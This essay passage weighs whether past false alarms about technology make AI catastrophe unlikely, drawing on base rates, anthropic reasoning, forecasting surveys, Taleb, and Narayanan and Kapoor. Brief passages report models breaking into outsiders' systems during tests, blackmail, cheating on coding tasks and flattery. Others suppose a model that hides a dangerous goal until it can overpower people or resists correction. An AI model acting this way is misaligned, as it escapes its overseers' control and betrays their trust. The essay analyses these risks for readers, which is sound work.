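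In his account, these fears follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

This list is better evidence than one made up of coffee and trains, because the feared outcomes are at least comparable to the one feared from AI. But it is much shorter, with eight cases before AI and no destroyed civilizations. The rule of succession therefore gives a 10% chance that the next case destroys civilization, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 31%. The cases are also not independent, since half of them concern war.

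Several of the eight are also poor examples of failed predictions. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war. Landau-Taylor gives separate reasons to doubt the forecast, including wildfire smoke in 2017 that cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models predicted, but the behavior of soot doesn't show how often people who predict disaster are wrong. He also says that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, so pollution may belong with Y2K among the dangers that people averted.

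A prediction of catastrophe can fail even when great harm follows. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization. It did not, but the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population by Landau-Taylor's estimate. A list that records only whether civilization survived would count Baldwin's warning as a false alarm.

Landau-Taylor thinks the popularity of stories about technological catastrophe is a reason to demand a complete argument, with no critical steps skipped, and he recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits. His Palladium essay therefore does not rest its case on the number of past false alarms. He doubts that the technology of 2026 is especially close to destroying civilization, but accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown over time. The rule of succession assumes a constant chance of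 catastrophe, so it leaves out this trend.

### Extinctions that nobody could record

Even a fair list of past technologies could not include one that had wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to write the list. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. None has been black, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and does not credit careful policy for the lack of a black ball.

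His main example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where people could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Any small group could then have destroyed a city, and governments would have struggled to ban glass, metal and batteries. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it does not.

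It is hard to say how much luck was involved, even in a case as well documented as the Cold War. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that other scholars, including John Mueller, think such a war was always very unlikely.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that luck is very hard to prove and that inventors do not draw blindly from the urn. New technologies develop step by step from existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map what is possible and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He offers this mapping as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. If he is right, his argument is also a problem for the skeptic's calculation, which treats the next technology as a blind draw. But nobody has such a map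 yet, and Ćirković acknowledges that critics may think the task too complex.

The record might also be distorted in a more basic way, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous its past was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have left no observers. They were writing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the same reasoning can apply to inventions. On the most extreme version of this view, a record without extinctions is no evidence of safety.

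Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this conclusion. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Someone who has pulled the trigger of a gun aimed at themselves 30 times and is still alive has good reason to suspect that the gun is not loaded, even though they would not have lived to observe the other result.

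Thomas makes the point with an imaginary series of supervolcanoes. Before each generation there is an unknown chance p of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance q. Suppose that after n generations the survivors find k eruptions in the geological record. The probability of this history, with no fatal eruption, is proportional to

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ qᵏ

The last factor does not depend on p, so it cancels when the survivors compare values of p. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips, so the survivors can estimate p from the observed frequency as usual. If every eruption would be fatal, a history without eruptions has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the calculation with 30 scares.

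Thomas accepts the opposing argument's point that, among histories in which life survives, the observed frequency of eruptions tends to be lower than the true frequency. But long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and in his model the two effects cancel out.

Thomas also explains why humanity's survival differs from ordinary cases of survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none has died of a heart attack, because some people would reach 100 even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. A list of failed panics is like the group of centenarians, because its compiler could have filled it no matter how many other fears came true. Thomas's argument implies that humanity's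 survival is more like the random group, because humanity would probably not have survived if technologies had been very dangerous.

This seems right, so the skeptic can count humanity's survival as evidence. But in Thomas's model, every generation faces the same kind of eruption with the same probability. He acknowledges that we have little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind, caused by technology that does not yet exist. Surviving the printing press and the atomic bomb is evidence about a later invention only to the extent that the invention is dangerous in similar ways.

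## How skeptics answer with base rates and causes

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases, and then adjust it for what is unusual about the current case. Some skeptics apply this outside view to AI. They argue that humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero, and anyone who predicts extinction must justify a higher estimate. They add that specialists tend to overestimate the dangers in their own field, and that forecasts more than about ten years ahead are too unreliable to guide policy.

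A base rate of zero cannot be the final answer, because every extinct species also had a perfect survival record until it died out. A careful skeptic would treat it as a reason to start with a low estimate. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and if each year counts as a trial, the rule of succession gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance of extinction by 2100. Raising that estimate to 10% would require evidence about 450 times more probable if extinction is coming than if it is not. That standard is demanding, but ordinary evidence sometimes meets it, as when a newspaper report convinces readers that a particular set of lottery numbers won, despite prior odds of millions to one against those numbers.

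The starting point depends on the choice of years as the reference class, the set of cases from which the base rate comes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable about a Ponzi scheme, a heckler asks whether the outside view shows that people do better when they stop thinking. The Epistemologist replies that a method counts as the outside view only if there is just one defensible reference class and the new case is as similar to the cases in it as they are to each other. Predicting when someone will finish their holiday shopping meets both conditions, since this year's shopping is as similar to last year's as last year's was to the year before.

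A base rate is a good guide when the reference class is clear and the future resembles the past, and human extinction meets neither condition. Thirty harmless technologies gave a 3% chance that the next would be catastrophic, but if the class is species, nearly all that ever lived are extinct. A year in which people build machines more capable than themselves would also differ from 1300 far more than 1300 differed from 1200. A skeptic may doubt that any such year is coming, but then the case for low risk rests mainly on that doubt, and humanity's 300,000 years of survival add little. These objections remove a reason for thinking the risk must be tiny, but they don't show that it is high.

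### What the forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to trust the superforecasters more. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, but that is as much a reason to ignore the lower forecast as the higher one.

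The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Most of the estimated risk therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, and a record of past extinctions contains no information about that.

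Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability of an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the general public 35%. So the forecasters best known for using base rates expect serious harm from AI, even though they gave extinction a very low probability in 2022.

Taleb objects to forecasts of this form, whatever probability they give. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, he complains that they reduce an event to yes or no and ignore its size. A war that kills two people and a war that kills 600,000 both count as a "yes". As a trader, he could think a market would probably rise and still bet against it. A market with a 90% chance of gaining 1% and a 10% chance of losing 20% will usually rise, but the average result is a loss of 1.1%.

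The institute's threshold has this limitation, since it counts a catastrophe that kills 11% of humanity the same as one that kills everyone. Even the lower estimate of 2% implies at least 16 million deaths on average in a world of eight billion people. The objection has less force against a forecast of extinction, because the number of deaths doesn't vary beyond killing everyone. It still applies when people hear 0.38% and treat it as zero.

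### Why people can trust airliners

Skeptics also reply that the turkey story proves too much. If a long safe record were worthless as evidence, people would have no good reason to board an airliner, and they plainly have one. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the turkey as if it discredited every safe record. What it shows about AI depends on why the airliner record is so convincing.

Taleb gave Walker a test for whether a calm record can be trusted. He assumes that a process can produce extremes unless something known about it rules them out. Biology rules out a person 500 kilometers tall, but no physical limit applies to a price, and an epidemic can keep multiplying. Airliners pass the test because engineers understand why they fly and why they crash, there have been a great many flights, and one crash cannot cause the next or kill many more people than are on board.

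The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it, a principle the philosopher Huw Price has called "big bang, low bar." A one-in-a-million chance of losing an aircraft with 200 people on board amounts to 0.0002 expected deaths, while the same chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000.

The history of aviation also gives skeptics a better argument than the record alone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They point out that cars and planes became safe because people built successive versions, watched what went wrong and fixed it. They say the same process made OpenAI's language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, with no single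 breakthrough in alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Engineers can correct a weaker AI, but with one that strong, their methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between weak and dangerous AI. They compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, people will see failures and learn from them.

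Investigators learned to make aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash left nearly everyone else alive. The same approach will work for AI if its dangerous faults first appear in survivable forms and people recognize them. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a very large one. Those who disagree with the skeptics worry that a model with a dangerous goal could behave well until it is able to overpower people, and that fixing its visible faults would not remove the goal.

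### Which experience counts

Some readers of Yudkowsky's parable thought he had given the Spokesperson's opponents a more complicated argument than they needed. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that Bernie Bankman is probably a cheat because people who offer extremely lucrative deals have usually turned out to be cheats, such deals have very rarely turned out well, and the future tends to resemble the past. This argument uses induction from experience and needs no theory of Bankman's hidden motives. Another reader complained that a real empiricist would look up normal investment returns and the history of Ponzi schemes instead of relying on one set of figures.

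These readers are right about how to catch Bankman. But as a third reader answered, someone had to decide to compare him with other people who offer lucrative deals, while the Spokesperson had compared him with his own past payouts. Both comparisons use real observations, but they support opposite predictions. Choosing between them requires some idea of what makes investments alike.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. The Scientist in his parable proposes extrapolating only within the obvious context of past observations. The Epistemologist replies that a swindle also has contexts, the period when the swindler pays out and the period when he keeps the money. At the other extreme, someone could refuse to believe that electrons will weigh the same next year because every measurement so far was made before then. People have to use everything else they know about the world to argue about which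 contexts matter.

The right reference class is much less obvious for AI than for Bankman. One person puts AI with electricity and the printing press, another with the arrival of a more capable species, and a third with the chatbots that millions of people already use without trouble. The commenter's method doesn't settle which class is right, so the skeptic needs a reason to think AI resembles the members of one class in the ways that matter.

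### Slow diffusion and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer such a reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades and that people can and should stay in control of it. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

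*AI as Normal Technology* argues that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it affects society, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on the paper illustrate the stages with programming. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption means individuals using the editor to create simple apps, and full adaptation would mean software tailored to each person. Better models speed up the first stage, but the later ones depend on habits, organizations and laws.

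The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduces Narayanan's view as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for them to give people a road map. Unlike the argument from past panics, this view includes a cause common to earlier technologies and AI. Hospitals and companies were slow to reorganize around electricity and computers, and the same kinds of institution now have to reorganize around AI.

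Narayanan and Kapoor support this with figures on use in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted their view of the labor market. When he wrote, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

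Slow diffusion is a much weaker reason to rule out a catastrophe, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for deliberate misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to Thompson, explains that an attacker need not wait for organizations to adopt the technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting bugs, without restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials.

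Adoption has also been quickest where a runaway process would begin. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) remarks that their community is the first to have to ask how to adapt, in software engineering and AI research. Hospitals' caution about adopting AI does not slow a laboratory that uses its own models to build the next ones.

The other half of their case is that people can control AI systems even without giving them good goals, which the newsletter says "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the scenario AI 2027, disputes six of their theses, including this one. Events in 2026 give some support to each side. In June the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, which shows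 that a state can still restrict a model after its release, but not that anyone could restrain a model trying to evade control. Claude models had meanwhile broken into outsiders' systems during tests, and METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models in July mainly to their limited abilities. If control were easy, safeguards would probably deserve more of the credit.

In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems automate the research that improves them. In July 2026 Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity of that kind occurs. They still doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove bottlenecks in the outside world by redesigning itself. The turkey story does not rebut this argument,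 because the argument rests on causes and they have said what would weaken it.

### Whether anyone argues like the Spokesperson

Defenders of the skeptics also complain that Yudkowsky's Spokesperson is a straw man. In LessWrong's annual review of old posts, readers disagreed about this. One voted for the parable because the argument had been "going around" and they knew of no better rebuttal. Another had looked for people making the argument in 2024 and found none. This reviewer then asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 for examples, and its first concrete suggestion was Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who in 2015 compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. But Ng was not extrapolating from the absence of killer robots, since his comparison left open that they might one day exist.

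Another comment on the page with Yudkowsky's parable cites *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as a real case of the Spokesperson's reasoning, though the match is only partial. Barnett and colleagues do come close to that reasoning when they say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, which they call direct evidence. They compare suspicion of AI to suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. But people trust the coworker because they know from long experience that office poisoners are extremely rare, whatever the cookies look like, and they have no such experience with advanced AI.

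The rest of the essay is unlike the Spokesperson, as the doubting reviewer pointed out. Barnett and colleagues take the theory that training gives AI alien drives and ask what it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed misbehavior that they thought fitted the theory, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the list is better evidence that AI has picked up human drives. They also reject the comparison of training with evolution. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network, more as learning does in a brain. For example, a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably learn to condemn it too.

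This argument is about hidden causes, so the turkey story doesn't answer it. The reviewer suggested better replies. An alien mind would use human language to persuade or threaten people, so both theories predict humanlike misbehavior. Some behavior of current models is also strange by human standards, such as their responses to specially designed inputs. Barnett and colleagues set those inputs aside because they see no reason to think that a superintelligent system's environment would select inputs to fool it. Which theory fits better is an empirical question, and Barnett and colleagues are right to demand that the pessimists' theory make predictions about systems that exist now.

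The Spokesperson therefore doesn't represent the best skeptics well, but does fairly represent the people Kevin Roose had described, who discount warnings because each new system fails to end the world. This common habit can influence policy even if no one defends it in an essay, and the parable is useful against it.

### When Taleb would worry

Taleb does not use the turkey to warn about AI. He told Walker that his precautionary principle, a rule for acting before the evidence of harm is complete, applies only to engineering whose effects are irreversible and poorly understood, and whose harm can multiply through a whole system. His example is Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows. With fewer sparrows to eat them, insects multiplied, which Taleb says caused the great famine.

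The rule applies to genetically modified organisms once someone releases them into nature, but not to nuclear power, because a reactor exploding in California does no damage in Bogotá. It never applies to research, so he would not have stopped anyone from studying whether genes can be modified.

When Walker raised AI, Taleb called the fear of machines taking over "a stretch of the imagination". He said that robots could not climb stairs, people can shut down their computers, and many steps separate a program from an autonomous colony. Walker answered that most people who worry about AI do not see robotics as the obstacle, because a system that automated AI research could solve such problems later. Taleb said he wanted to see whether it could. If it did, he said, "Let's worry about it", and people could then impose constraints.

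His position is consistent with the turkey story as long as his reasons hold. He bases his view on mechanisms that he thinks rule out the extreme case, especially the off switch, and not on the lack of past disasters. But software is much less confined to one place than a reactor, since anyone with the files can run copies in California and Bogotá at the same time. If AI could also act independently and resist correction, it would fit his description of a systemic and irreversible danger.

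His condition is no longer remote. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research "will be end-to-end automated" (Clark 2026). He knows the work closely but also has a stake in it. METR's autumn judgment that Anthropic's models may have passed an early warning threshold also supports this view.

On the other side, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. They think AI is improving quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check and falling behind on the rest. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

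Taleb's exemption for research is a poor fit for AI systems that do AI research. A geneticist can study a modified plant in a greenhouse, and the danger that concerns Taleb begins when someone plants it outside. An AI system that does AI research is already in use during the research. Anyone waiting to see whether it can do the work has to let it try, and the attempt may produce a more capable system.
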